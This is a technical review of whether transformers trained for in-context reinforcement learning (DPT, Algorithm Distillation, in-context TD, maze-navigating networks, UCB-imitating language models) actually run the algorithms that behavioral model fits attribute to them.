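Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits with five options. They drew each option's average reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training set had 100,000 records of up to 500 steps. For each record, they randomly drew how often to choose each option, so some records covered all the options and others mostly repeated one.

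They then tested the network on 200 new tasks, starting from an empty record. They measured cumulative regret, the total difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the options chosen. DPT did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 steps. It also remained competitive when they changed the noise level or replaced the rewards with wins and losses.

The result shows that DPT explores effectively, even though it trained on records of actions it had not chosen. It is much weaker evidence of which rule DPT follows, because UCB and Thompson sampling had similar regret in this experiment but can make opposite choices given the same history. Regret has the same weakness as total reward in the study by Duffin and colleagues, where two different learning models earned about the same amount.

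The Thompson sampler in the comparison also differed slightly from the intended algorithm. Its prior for the options' average rewards was a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the uniform distribution they were drawn from. An ideal DPT would use the uniform distribution itself. The two should become nearly identical after many tries, when the data outweigh the prior, but they can differ early on, when exploration matters most.

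In these bandit tasks, Lee and colleagues also shuffled the records and gave the network no explicit information about the position of each step. This should push the network toward rules that ignore the order of outcomes, such as Thompson sampling, rather than rules that depend on it, such as the Rescorla-Wagner model.

### A common framework for both methods

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put AD and DPT into one framework. A context algorithm collects the records, and an expert supplies the action the transformer should predict at each step. In AD, one algorithm does both. In DPT, the expert is given the task and supplies its best action. Lin and colleagues add a more practical version, in which the expert isn't given the task and estimates the best action from the complete record, including steps not yet in the transformer's input.

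In all these cases, training pushes the transformer toward the expert's average behavior given the visible history:

$$\overline{\text{Alg}}_E(a \mid D_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Alg}_E(a \mid D_T, M) \mid D_{t-1}\right]$$

Here D_T is the complete record, M is the task, and the average is over all tasks and later events consistent with the history so far. In AD, the source already uses only the visible history, so averaging doesn't change it and the target is the source. In DPT, averaging the best action over the tasks that are still possible gives Thompson sampling.

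Unlike Lee and colleagues' theorem, this framework comes with a bound for a limited amount of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the trained transformer and its target, added up over T steps, is at most

$$c\,T\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The gap is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over histories that the target algorithm would produce. Here c is a constant, n is the number of training records, and 𝒩 measures how many meaningfully different algorithms the transformer could represent. The last term, ε, is the error that would remain even with the best possible weights.

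The distribution ratio ℛ measures how much the target's choices differ from those of the algorithm that collected the data:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{s=1}^{T} \frac{\text{target's probability of action } a_s}{\text{collector's probability of action } a_s}\right]$$

The average is again over histories that the target would produce. In AD the two algorithms are identical, so ℛ is 1. In DPT it can be very large. If the collector picks between two options by coin flip and the target always has a single choice, each step multiplies the ratio by 1/0.5 = 2. After 20 steps the ratio exceeds a million, and keeping the bound the same takes about a million times as many records. The ratio grows less with Thompson sampling because its early choices are often close to even, but it still grows once Thompson sampling settles on an option.

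Lin and colleagues recommend adding records from an algorithm that resembles the target. In their DPT experiment, half the records came from random choices and half from Thompson sampling. Every history is then at least half as likely in the training data as under Thompson sampling, so ℛ can't exceed 2.

### Algorithms that transformers can represent

The bound is useful only if some setting of the transformer's weights makes ε small. Lin and colleagues prove that such settings exist for three algorithms. One of them, LinUCB, applies the UCB idea to options whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, and it estimates the weights in those sums by regression. In their construction, the transformer's layers carry out the regression by repeated small corrections, and the number of layers needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

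Thompson sampling for the same kind of task also requires the square root of a matrix, which the layers approximate with ratios of polynomials. The third algorithm, UCB-VI, extends UCB to tasks where actions change the agent's situation. A transformer can match UCB-VI's choice probabilities exactly, with a number of layers that depends only on the length of an episode.

The proofs for LinUCB and UCB-VI use softened versions of the algorithms that choose by softmax over the upper confidence bounds. These versions give every option some probability, which would also prevent the infinite penalties that plain UCB receives when fitted to behavior.

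However, these proofs show what a transformer can do, and the bound that would connect them to the networks Lin and colleagues trained is far too loose. Their LinUCB experiment had 200 steps, 10 options, 5 features and 100,000 training records. With these values, and transformers large enough for the construction, their limit on the logarithm of 𝒩 is about 3 trillion, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee of accuracy with only 100,000 records. The trained network may still be accurate, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiment.

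In the experiment, the AD transformer's regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. Lin and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap reflects the network's limited size. They tested DPT on a task with five options that win or lose. UCB performed better than Thompson sampling on this task, but the transformer's regret matched Thompson sampling's. This is better evidence than the earlier DPT experiment, because a network that had just found an effective way to explore could have landed closer to UCB. The test still compares only average performance, and other rules could have the same regret.

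Lin and colleagues also point out that the bound applies only to the kinds of tasks used in training. In early experiments, their transformers did not generalize well to different reward distributions or to longer tasks. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPT coped well with new noise levels and reward types, so robustness outside the training distribution probably depends on details of the setup. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm a trained transformer runs.

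### Reading temporal-difference learning from the weights

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) criticize Lin and colleagues' constructions as overly complicated and note that there is no evidence that training produces them. They designed a much simpler construction and checked whether trained networks had the same weights.

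Their networks predict values instead of choosing actions. An agent moves between states in a fixed way and collects rewards, and the network has to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total future reward to expect from it, with later rewards counting less. Temporal-difference learning (TD) does this by describing each state with a list of features φ and estimating its value as the weighted sum w·φ. After a move from a state with features φ to one with features φ′, and a reward R, it updates the weights:

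$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(R + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi' - w\cdot\phi)\,\phi$$

The discount factor γ determines how much the future counts. The term in brackets is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model. TD becomes that model if γ is 0 and each option has a single feature of its own.

Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with linear attention can perform these updates. Ordinary attention compares the items in the input and uses a softmax to turn the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. In their construction, each layer performs one update that uses all n moves in the record at once:

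$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l\cdot\phi_{j+1} - w_l\cdot\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

The input is a table with one column for each past move. Each of these columns holds the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. One more column holds the features of the state whose value the network should estimate, with a 0 in place of the reward. Every layer changes only the bottom row, which initially holds the rewards.

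The weights w start at 0, so the first prediction error for each move equals its reward. To update a column, the layer compares the column's features with those of every past state, multiplies each comparison by that state's current prediction error, and adds the average to the column's bottom entry. In the columns for past moves, the result is the new prediction error. In the last column, it is the negative of the estimated value, and the output reverses the sign. The output is exactly what TD would give, but the network never stores w, so someone who searched its activity for the learned weights would not find them.

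A one-layer network can do this in two ways. The full construction uses the features of the next state to update the prediction errors of past moves, ready for the next layer. With only one layer, nothing uses those updated errors. The last column has zeros in place of next-state features, so removing this part of the weights leaves the output the same for every input. Either version computes

$$w_1 = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} R_{j+1}\,\phi_j$$

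This formula doesn't contain γ, and it is also the first step of an ordinary regression that predicts immediate rewards from features. We therefore can't tell from a one-layer network's output whether its algorithm is better called "TD" or "regression".

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated value-prediction tasks. The layers shared one set of weights, all of them trainable. The training objective measured only how good the value estimates were, but the weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction apart from an overall scale. In additional experiments, training produced the full construction in networks with two, three or four layers, and the simpler version in one-layer networks. It did not produce residual gradient, a rival method that the same architecture can also implement.

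This is the strongest of these cases, because the researchers could compare the trained weights with weights they had proved to implement in-context TD. However, in-context TD did not emerge when either the features or the way the agent moved between states stayed the same in every training task.

There is also no proof that training must reach these weights. Wang and colleagues analyze a one-layer network trained with averaged updates, assuming that the features are independent of the rest of the task and symmetrically distributed. They prove that once the weights have a certain form, further training keeps them in that form. The proof doesn't show that training reaches that form from a random start, and the form also includes weights that their results don't identify as TD.

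Even when the weights are known, the algorithm's name can lead a researcher to fit the wrong model to behavior. Suppose γ = 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and one option has given rewards of 1, 0 and 1. A three-layer network that follows the construction estimates the option's value as 0.33 after the first layer, 0.50 after the second and 0.58 after the third. It would give the same estimates if the rewards had come in the order 1, 1, 0. The Rescorla-Wagner model, which updates once per trial, ends at 0.625 for the first order and 0.375 for the second. Both are forms of temporal-difference learning with the same learning rate, but they have different update rules.

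These networks also make no choices, so a behavioral fit has nothing to work with until a researcher adds a choice rule.

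## The view that choices alone cannot show the mechanism

A behavioral fit cannot separate two computations that produce the same choices. On this view, identifying an algorithm takes evidence from inside the agent, such as what its internal activity represents and what happens when a researcher interferes with it. Such evidence is hard to get from a brain but fairly easy from a transformer. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined transformers trained to find rewards in mazes by decision pretraining, the method used to train DPT. They concluded that the networks used neither of the two kinds of learning researchers usually look for in such behavior.

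### Three ways to make the same choices

The two usual candidates are model-free and model-based learning, where "model" means the agent's own map of its environment. A model-free agent stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it through prediction errors, as the Rescorla-Wagner model does. A model-based agent learns where each action leads and uses this map to compare possible futures when it chooses. As Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, model-free choices take little computation but rely on stored values that adapt slowly, while planning takes more computation but can respond at once when something changes.

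These two methods, and others, can produce identical choices. Suppose an agent stands in an open grid with a reward three squares to the right and one square up. The reward is worth 1, and every move that delays it multiplies its value by 0.9. After enough experience, a model-free agent stores a value of 0.73 for moving right or up, and 0.59 for moving left or down. A model-based agent calculates the same values by working through the possible routes. A third agent might work out that the reward lies about 18 degrees above the horizontal and move right, the closest available direction, without using values or routes. All three can reach the reward in four moves.

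### Fang and Rajan's mazes

Fang and Rajan gave a three-layer transformer its current position and a record of remembered transitions, each listing a position, an action, the next position and any reward. The network's task was to choose the best action from its current position.

The experiments used two kinds of environment, both inspired by research on rodents. One was a 5-by-5 grid, where the reward can be up to eight moves away. The other was a branching maze, or tree, with seven layers. If every passage in the tree splits in two, the maze has 127 positions, and a trip between two dead ends can take twelve moves.

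The network received a sensory code for each position, a list of numbers standing for what an animal would perceive there, instead of coordinates. The test environments had new codes, so the network couldn't rely on a memorized link between a code and an action. It had to use the record to work out how the positions were connected.

The network earned nearly the maximum return once its record contained a single reward. It also took shortcuts in more than 60% of test runs, compared with 2% by chance, so it wasn't just retracing remembered routes.

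Simple model-free learning does not easily produce such behavior. In basic Q-learning, a standard model-free method, each action's value changes according to the reward and the value of the next position. If an agent with no prior values walks five steps to a reward, only the last step gains value. On the next walk along the same route, the step before it also gains value, and the first step gains value only on the fifth walk. Replaying stored experience speeds this up, but good choices after one reward still look much more like planning than model-free learning.

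### Looking for values and plans inside the network

Fang and Rajan first looked for stored values by decoding, which means training a simple readout to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. A model-free learner's activity should contain the values of positions or actions, because those values determine its choices. A planner may also compute values while comparing routes, so this mainly tests the model-free account.

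Values could be decoded from the network in the gridworlds, but Fang and Rajan attribute this to the network's representation of location. In an open grid, a position's value depends only on its distance from the reward, so a readout can recover values from a network that represents the position and the reward's location but never computes a value. The trees are a better test because distance there depends on how the passages connect. Decoding in the trees did not support a model-free account.

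They then used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A planner that simulates a route has to link the steps between its current position and the reward, so the memories of those steps should contribute heavily to its decision. A model-free learner would no longer need those memories, because its stored values already summarize what it has learned. The memories of steps along the route did not contribute to the decision in the way that simulating a route would require.

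Attribution only estimates a contribution, so Fang and Rajan also intervened on attention, which passes information between the tokens in a transformer's input. The network chooses its action at the query token, which holds the current position. They blocked this token's attention to selected memories. If the network planned its route there, losing access to the steps in between should ruin its decision. The results again counted against planning at decision time.

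The network is also probably too shallow to plan step by step. A three-layer transformer applies only three rounds of attention to a query token before it outputs an action. If each round followed one remembered transition, the network could plan only three moves ahead, far short of the longest routes in either environment.

The case against planning at decision time is stronger than the case against model-free learning. A model-free learner wouldn't need the intermediate memories either, so the attribution and blocking results do not count against model-free learning. The only evidence against it is the speed of learning and the decoding results, which are ambiguous in the gridworlds.

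Even the case against planning is limited, because "decision time" here refers only to the query token. The tokens that hold the memories also exchange information as the network processes them, so the network could have done some of the planning there, before the query token used the result.

### The strategies that Fang and Rajan propose

Fang and Rajan suggest that the network stores intermediate results in its memory tokens and uses them when it has to act. They propose a different strategy for each environment.

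Fang and Rajan propose that the network in the gridworlds computes the angle from its current position to the reward, like the last agent in the earlier example. This requires an internal map of the grid that works with any set of sensory codes. They found that the network's representations of different environments lined up even though the environments used different codes.

They propose that, in the trees, the network tags the remembered steps on the critical path, which leads from the entrance to the reward. If the route from the entrance to the reward is left, right, right, the network tags those three steps. At a junction on the path, it only has to take the tagged step. Anywhere else, it can move back toward the entrance until it reaches the path or the reward. This rule gives the shortest route from every position, and the tags stay the same wherever the agent starts.

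It is debatable whether the tree strategy falls outside both standard categories. It is not model-free in the usual sense, because its tags are not values and did not come from prediction errors. But it finds the path to a reward, as a planner does, so someone who counts planning done in advance could reasonably call it model-based. The experiments rule out a search carried out by the query token, but not all planning.

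The proposals are also less certain than the temporal-difference result in the previous section, which was based on the trained weights. Fang and Rajan analyzed the best of several trained models, so other networks with the same training may have learned different solutions. Internal analysis can also provide evidence for planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism of planning in a recurrent network for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

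### What a standard fit would probably report

Fang and Rajan did not fit learning models to their network's choices, so what such a fit would find is a matter of inference. A common approach is to fit a hybrid model that mixes the two kinds of value. In the version that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, the value of an initial choice is

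$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{MB}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}$$

The weight w is 0 for a purely model-free agent and 1 for a purely model-based one. The fit estimates w together with a learning rate and an inverse temperature.

If these were the only candidate learners, a fit to the network's choices would probably favor the model-based one. Suppose a researcher records 50 decisions made soon after the first reward, at positions that basic Q-learning has not yet reached. Each position has four possible moves, one of which is best, and the network picks the best move 45 times. The model-free learner gives every move a probability of 0.25, for a log-likelihood of −69.3. A model-based learner that gives the best move a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally has a log-likelihood of −21.7. The gap of about 48 is far larger than any plausible difference in the penalty for extra parameters.

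The same decisions would provide little information about w. While all model-free values are still 0, a hybrid with w = 0.5 and twice the inverse temperature makes exactly the same predictions as a pure model-based learner. Selection by BIC would then favor the simpler, purely model-based version.

The result would also depend on what information the model-based learner has. If it built its map only from the record, it couldn't plan a shortcut through a connection that hadn't yet appeared there. The hybrid model above avoids this problem because it has the correct transition probabilities from the start. A model-based learner with the full layout of the maze could also explain the shortcuts.

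The researcher would then report that the network is model-based. That description would summarize its choices well, but if Fang and Rajan are right, it would be wrong about how the network makes them.

Choices could still reveal the error in the gridworlds. With the reward three squares to the right and one up, a planner is indifferent between right and up, while an agent that rounds the angle always goes right. This test would work only if the best actions used in training did not favor either move, since any network could learn to copy that preference. Another test would be to put a wall in the way. An agent that followed the angle would run into it, while a planner would go around. But a network trained on open grids might fail for other reasons. A researcher would also have little reason to run either test without first thinking of the angle strategy.

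### Earlier conclusions drawn from behavior

Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with earlier studies that used behavior to classify how meta-trained agents learn. Meta-trained agents are networks trained on many related tasks until they can learn a new one without changing their weights. Much of the earlier work uses the two-step task, in which the agent chooses between two actions, reaches one of two states, and may receive a reward there.

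In the version in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), the left action leads to the left state 75% of the time and to the right state otherwise, and the right action does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Researchers look at whether the agent repeats its action on the next trial. After a reward in a state that the action rarely leads to, a model-free agent tends to repeat the action, because a reward followed it. A model-based agent tends to switch, because the other action is more likely to lead back to that state.

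Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which carries information forward in an internal state. The network's choices on the two-step task showed what they call a "perfectly model-based profile", but they suspected that it was really model-free and had a useful way of representing the situation.

This could happen with an agent that follows a simple lookup rule. The agent chooses left after a reward in the left state or no reward in the right state, and chooses right otherwise. The table shows whether each agent tends to repeat its last action.

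| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based | Lookup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare state, reward | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Usual state, no reward | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Rare state, no reward | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

The lookup rule matches model-based learning in every row without predicting where an action will lead. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learns such a rule by treating the last state and outcome as a cue and storing separate action values for each combination. They also simulated a "latent-state" agent, which infers the state that currently gives more reward and responds to each possibility in a fixed way. Both made choices that looked model-based and got more reward than ordinary model-free agents, so training could favor them.

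Akam and colleagues also found that, in a simplified task, an error in the analysis itself could make even an ordinary model-free agent look model-based, because the agent's values at the start of a trial were correlated with what happened next. Adding a term to the analysis fixed this, but it did not detect the agent that used the last outcome as a cue.

Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave a recurrent network a memory for past episodes and tested it on a two-step task that sometimes showed a cue from an earlier episode. To determine which algorithms the network had learned, they fitted a weighted mixture of four strategies to its choices: model-free and model-based learning, each using either the last episode or the cued one. All the strategies except model-free learning from the cued episode contributed to the fit. This shows which combination of the four best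 predicts the choices, but the mixture had no separate term for a strategy like the lookup rule, whose choices could easily have counted toward the model-based weight.

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from GPT-3's choices on the two-step task that the model "relies on a deliberate model-based approach". *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) questions a similar inference about more recent systems. Researchers often take a language model's improvement from past attempts and rewards as evidence of reinforcement learning, but other forms of in-context learning could also produce that improvement.

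### Better behavioral tests and the limits of internal ones

Defenders of fitting can answer that these mistakes call for better tasks and longer candidate lists. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the usual destinations of the two actions sometimes swap. After a swap, a fixed rule such as "reward on the left, so choose left" gives the wrong answer, while a planner can update its map. Fang and Rajan's new sensory codes also prevent the network from relying on fixed responses, but they do not rule out following an angle or a set of tags. A task that rules out one imitation of planning may therefore still allow others.

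More detailed behavioral data can help too. Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared four families of models on recurrent networks trained on a two-step task: model-free, model-based, latent-state, and models that use the last outcome as a cue. The model-based and latent-state families fit best overall, but only the latent-state model's trial-by-trial predictions were consistent with the networks' action probabilities. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the view that choices cannot reveal the mechanism. But the test required including the latent-state model among the candidates and having access to the networks' exact probabilities. Researchers studying people or animals see only the choice on each trial and have to estimate the probabilities from many trials.

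Internal tests can also mislead. As the gridworld values show, a readout may find a quantity that the network doesn't use, or miss one stored in a form too complex for the readout. Different attribution methods can identify different inputs as important. Blocking attention is more direct, but information from a blocked memory may already have spread to other tokens, and the intervention may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Internal evidence is most convincing when several methods give the same result and the proposed mechanism correctly predicts the effect of a new intervention.

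A different reply is that a fit need only describe the agent's policy, how its choices depend on its history. In another experiment, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues varied how quickly reward probabilities changed between episodes. They fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to their recurrent network and found higher learning rates when the probabilities changed faster. The same analysis of a simulated agent with a fixed learning rate found no such adjustment. Allowing for occasional random choices improved the fit to the network, which they took as a sign that its algorithm was not exactly Rescorla-Wagner. The fit still showed that the network adapted to the pace of change, whatever computation was responsible.

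*Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (Beron, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) models how mice choose between two water ports whose payoffs change. It shows that a regression on past choices and rewards, a reinforcement-learning model and a form of Bayesian inference are mathematically equivalent descriptions of the behavior. A researcher can predict the next choice with whichever model is most convenient, but needs brain recordings to find out whether the mouse's brain stores a value or a belief about which port is better.

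## Whether trained transformers run the algorithm they were trained on

A transformer trained to run one algorithm may have learned a different one. If so, a fit that rejects the intended algorithm could be correct.

### How training can miss its target

*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing only the loss function can change the ideal algorithm, and that three common losses lead to three different ones. Suppose a shop has to set a price, and its sales so far imply a 60% chance that the best price is $10 and a 40% chance that it is $20. With the loss used for DPT, the ideal network picks $10 with probability 0.6 and $20 with probability 0.4, which is posterior sampling. With squared error it always picks the average, $14, and with absolute error it always picks the median,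 $10. Neither the squared-error nor the absolute-error network varies its price in order to learn. Wang, Pan and colleagues construct problems in which the squared-error network keeps losing reward at a steady rate indefinitely.

Even with the right objective, a DPT network usually trains on histories produced by another agent's choices and then acts on histories produced by its own. This is why the error bound from Lin and colleagues contains the distribution ratio. A similar bound holds without the ratio on histories like those in the training data. A network can therefore predict almost perfectly on its training histories and still make errors on the histories it creates.

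Wang, Pan and colleagues reduce this mismatch by adding the network's own histories to the training data. In one experiment, they trained the network for 50 rounds on ordinary records and then for 80 rounds on a mixture, two thirds of which came from the network. This improved its performance, and the target stayed the same because the best prediction for a given history doesn't depend on how often that history occurs.

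On a bandit with 20 options, their network acted more greedily than UCB and Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 steps. It may still have been doing posterior sampling, because it had learned what the tasks were usually like, and a posterior sampler with an accurate prior could also do well with less exploration. The standard algorithms started without that knowledge. In sample runs, the network's decisions closely matched the ideal ones, but in some settings it outperformed the ideal predictor, so it must have departed from that predictor there. Wang, Pan and colleagues suggest that small errors help because they act as exploration.

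### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Lee and colleagues describe DPT as a way to get posterior sampling without deriving the updates by hand. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether this holds for trained networks. By their definition, a network is a posterior sampler if its choice probabilities have the form

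$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

Here D is the history, θ describes a possible task, p is the posterior probability of that task, and K is a fixed rule for acting in a known task. If K always picks the best option, this is Thompson sampling. The definition concerns only choices, so the network doesn't have to represent a posterior internally. It also allows any prior, so a network that learned the wrong distribution of tasks could still satisfy it.

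Chen, Du and colleagues derive two conditions from this definition. One is that histories with the same sufficient statistic must give the same choice probabilities. When rewards are wins or losses, the sufficient statistic is the number of wins and losses for each option. In the running example, A won 6 of 10 tries and B won 1 of 2. Those 12 trials could have happened in 27,720 orders, and a Thompson sampler chooses A with probability 8/13 after every one of them. The Rescorla-Wagner model fails this condition because it gives recent rewards more weight. When rewards are normally distributed with a known noise level, only the number of tries and the total reward for each option matter, so individual rewards can change as long as each option's total doesn't.

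The other condition, the martingale property, concerns how an agent expects its own probabilities to change. Suppose the Thompson sampler in the example tries B next. Its posterior gives B an even chance of winning. A win would lower the probability of choosing A to 6/13, and a loss would raise it to 10/13. The average is 8/13, exactly where it started. New evidence can move the probability either way, but an agent that could predict the direction should already have moved. In general,

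$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

where the average is over m further trials generated from the network's own predictions of actions and rewards.

An agent that always chooses at random also meets both conditions, so meeting them would not identify Thompson sampling. Failing either condition rules out a whole family of posterior samplers, provided the assumptions about rewards and continuations hold.

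### How Chen, Du and colleagues tested the networks

They trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits had five options each. Rewards were normally distributed in the Gaussian bandits and were wins or losses in the Bernoulli bandits. The linear bandits had ten options, with known features that determined their average rewards. Training used 80,000 tasks each for the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits and 800,000 for the linear bandits.

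DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the continuations that the martingale test needs. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT trains on the records of a Thompson sampler and predicts the next action and reward in them. This makes it similar to Algorithm Distillation, except that AD predicts only actions.

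To test the first condition, they changed each history in ways that preserve the sufficient statistic:

- Sorting arranges all the trials from the lowest reward to the highest.
- Replacement keeps the order of the actions but replaces each option's rewards with its average reward plus random noise, adjusted so that the total stays the same.

They compared the choice probabilities before and after the change for 5,000 histories, each from a different task. Some histories came from the network's own choices (online) and others from a separate policy (offline). The null hypothesis was that the average change is zero for every option. For the martingale test, they took one starting history for each setting, generated 5,000 continuations from it, and tested whether the average probabilities had changed.

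DPT, DPT′ and GDPT failed every test of the first condition at every history length. DPT′ also failed every martingale test. GDPT failed all but two of them, both on Bernoulli bandits with online starting histories (p = 0.099 and 0.094).

Some of these networks performed almost exactly like Thompson sampling. GDPT's regret in the Gaussian bandits closely followed a Thompson sampler's, as did the quality of its choices from fixed records, but its action probabilities differed. *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (2020) proves that a policy close enough to Thompson sampling must have similar regret. GDPT shows in practice that a policy can have similar regret without choosing actions with the same probabilities.

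### How large the violations are

The p-values are extraordinarily small, many of them below 10^−300, but with 5,000 histories even a slight average shift produces a tiny p-value. A standardized effect size is more informative. The test statistic T² is the sample size N times the squared average shift, measured in standard deviations and combined across options. The size of the shift is therefore

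$$d = \sqrt{T^2 / N}$$

For DPT on Gaussian bandits, sorting histories of 50 trials gave a p-value of 2.88 × 10^−112. With five options and 5,000 histories, this corresponds to T² ≈ 525 and d ≈ 0.32. The table gives the ranges for DPT across all history lengths and both types of history, calculated the same way from the published p-values.

| Bandit | Change to the history | Average shift, in standard deviations |
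|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Sorting | 0.32 to 0.51 |
| Gaussian | Replacement | 0.46 to more than 0.53 |
| Bernoulli | Sorting | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Linear | Sorting | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Linear | Replacement | 0.08 to 0.22 |

These shifts are well above the detection threshold, since the test would reject about four times in five at an average shift of 0.05. But they are measured in standard deviations of the changes across histories, so their size in probability depends on how much the changes vary. If the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, a shift of 0.32 is about a third of a point, which hardly matters to a behavioral fit. If it is 10 points, the same shift is about 3 points.

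The average can also hide much larger changes. If sorting raised the probability of an option by 10 percentage points in half the histories and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the average shift would be zero and the network would pass. The average absolute change would be a better measure for judging a fit. It could also be used to compare ordinary random orders of the same trials. Chen, Du and colleagues' test can't do this, because the average difference between two equally typical orders is zero whatever the network does.

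Their altered histories are quite unusual. A record of 500 rewards in ascending order would practically never occur in training. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 in training. An ideal sampler given the noise level ignores this difference. A network that estimates the noise from the record could reasonably become less certain, and would then fail the replacement test. Sorting doesn't change the spread of the rewards, so noise estimation can't explain the failures on sorted histories.

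The martingale results for DPT′ are harder to interpret because its reward prediction has the wrong target for this test. In the running example, B wins half the time on average across all the tasks that are still possible, but 70% of the time in the tasks where it is the better option. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best action, so a perfectly trained version would generate wins at the 70% rate whenever it picked B in a generated continuation. It would also overestimate A's win rate, but by less. After one generated trial, the average probability of choosing A would fall from 61.5% to 59.4%, even though the network's choice probabilities exactly matched those of Thompson sampling.

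GDPT doesn't have this problem, since it learns from the rewards that the chosen options gave. On Bernoulli bandits with online histories, its drift was at most about 0.05 standard deviations when starting after 50 trials, and more than 0.53 when starting after 400. But after 400 trials, a good learner's probabilities may barely vary between continuations. If their standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, a drift of 0.53 standard deviations is only about 0.05 percentage points.

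The tests are therefore strong evidence that the networks are not exact posterior samplers of the assumed kind, but Thompson sampling may still approximate their choices well.

### Whether the networks give recent rewards extra weight

The networks may behave a little like the Rescorla-Wagner model, giving more weight to recent rewards. If so, a fit that selected that model might have picked up a real feature of their behavior. Sorting each option's rewards from lowest to highest looks like a good test because it puts the highest rewards last.

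The Gaussian and Bernoulli tests can't detect extra weight on recent rewards by itself. The five options in these tasks are interchangeable because their average rewards all come from the same distribution. An agent that treats the options alike therefore chooses each one 20% of the time on average, whether or not the history is sorted. Sorting would raise all five values in a Rescorla-Wagner agent and could greatly change its choice after a particular history, but the average change for each option would be zero, so the agent would pass the test even though it violates the condition.

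The failures on these two bandits must therefore involve a difference in how the networks treat the option numbers. For example, sorting might make a network choose option 3 slightly more often on average and option 5 slightly less, and there is no reason for the ideal network to do this. The networks may also give recent rewards extra weight, but these results don't show it. The options in the linear bandits have different features and are not interchangeable, so extra weight on recent rewards could have contributed to the failures there.

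Chen, Du and colleagues also trained versions of DPT and DPT′ that can't use the order of the trials. They removed information about position, let every trial exchange information with every other, and averaged the results. Sorting therefore had no effect. Replacement still changed the average probabilities in the Gaussian bandits, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. They conclude that sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations.

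This shows that a network can fail without using order. It is weaker evidence about the original networks, because the modified ones had a different architecture and learned different weights. For DPT with online histories, the replacement effect fell from more than 0.53 standard deviations to between 0.21 and 0.29, so order may have mattered substantially. For DPT′ with offline histories of 50 trials, the effect rose from 0.13 to 0.47.

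A direct test would take a history and swap an early win on A with a recent loss on A. If the probability of choosing A consistently rises, the network gives recent rewards extra weight.

### Language models that learned a different form of UCB

A trained agent can also depart from a source algorithm whose formula is simple and known. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, to imitate UCB on bandits with five options. The prompt listed the number of pulls and the average reward for each option, and the model reasoned in text before naming its choice.

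In one method, the model received a reward of 1 if its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. The teacher chose the option with the largest

$$Q_k + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_k}}$$

where Q is the option's average reward, N the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t the number of trials so far. The 7-billion-weight model trained on Gaussian bandits settled on a different formula, which appeared in 98% of its written explanations:

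$$Q_k + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N_k+1)}{N_k}}$$

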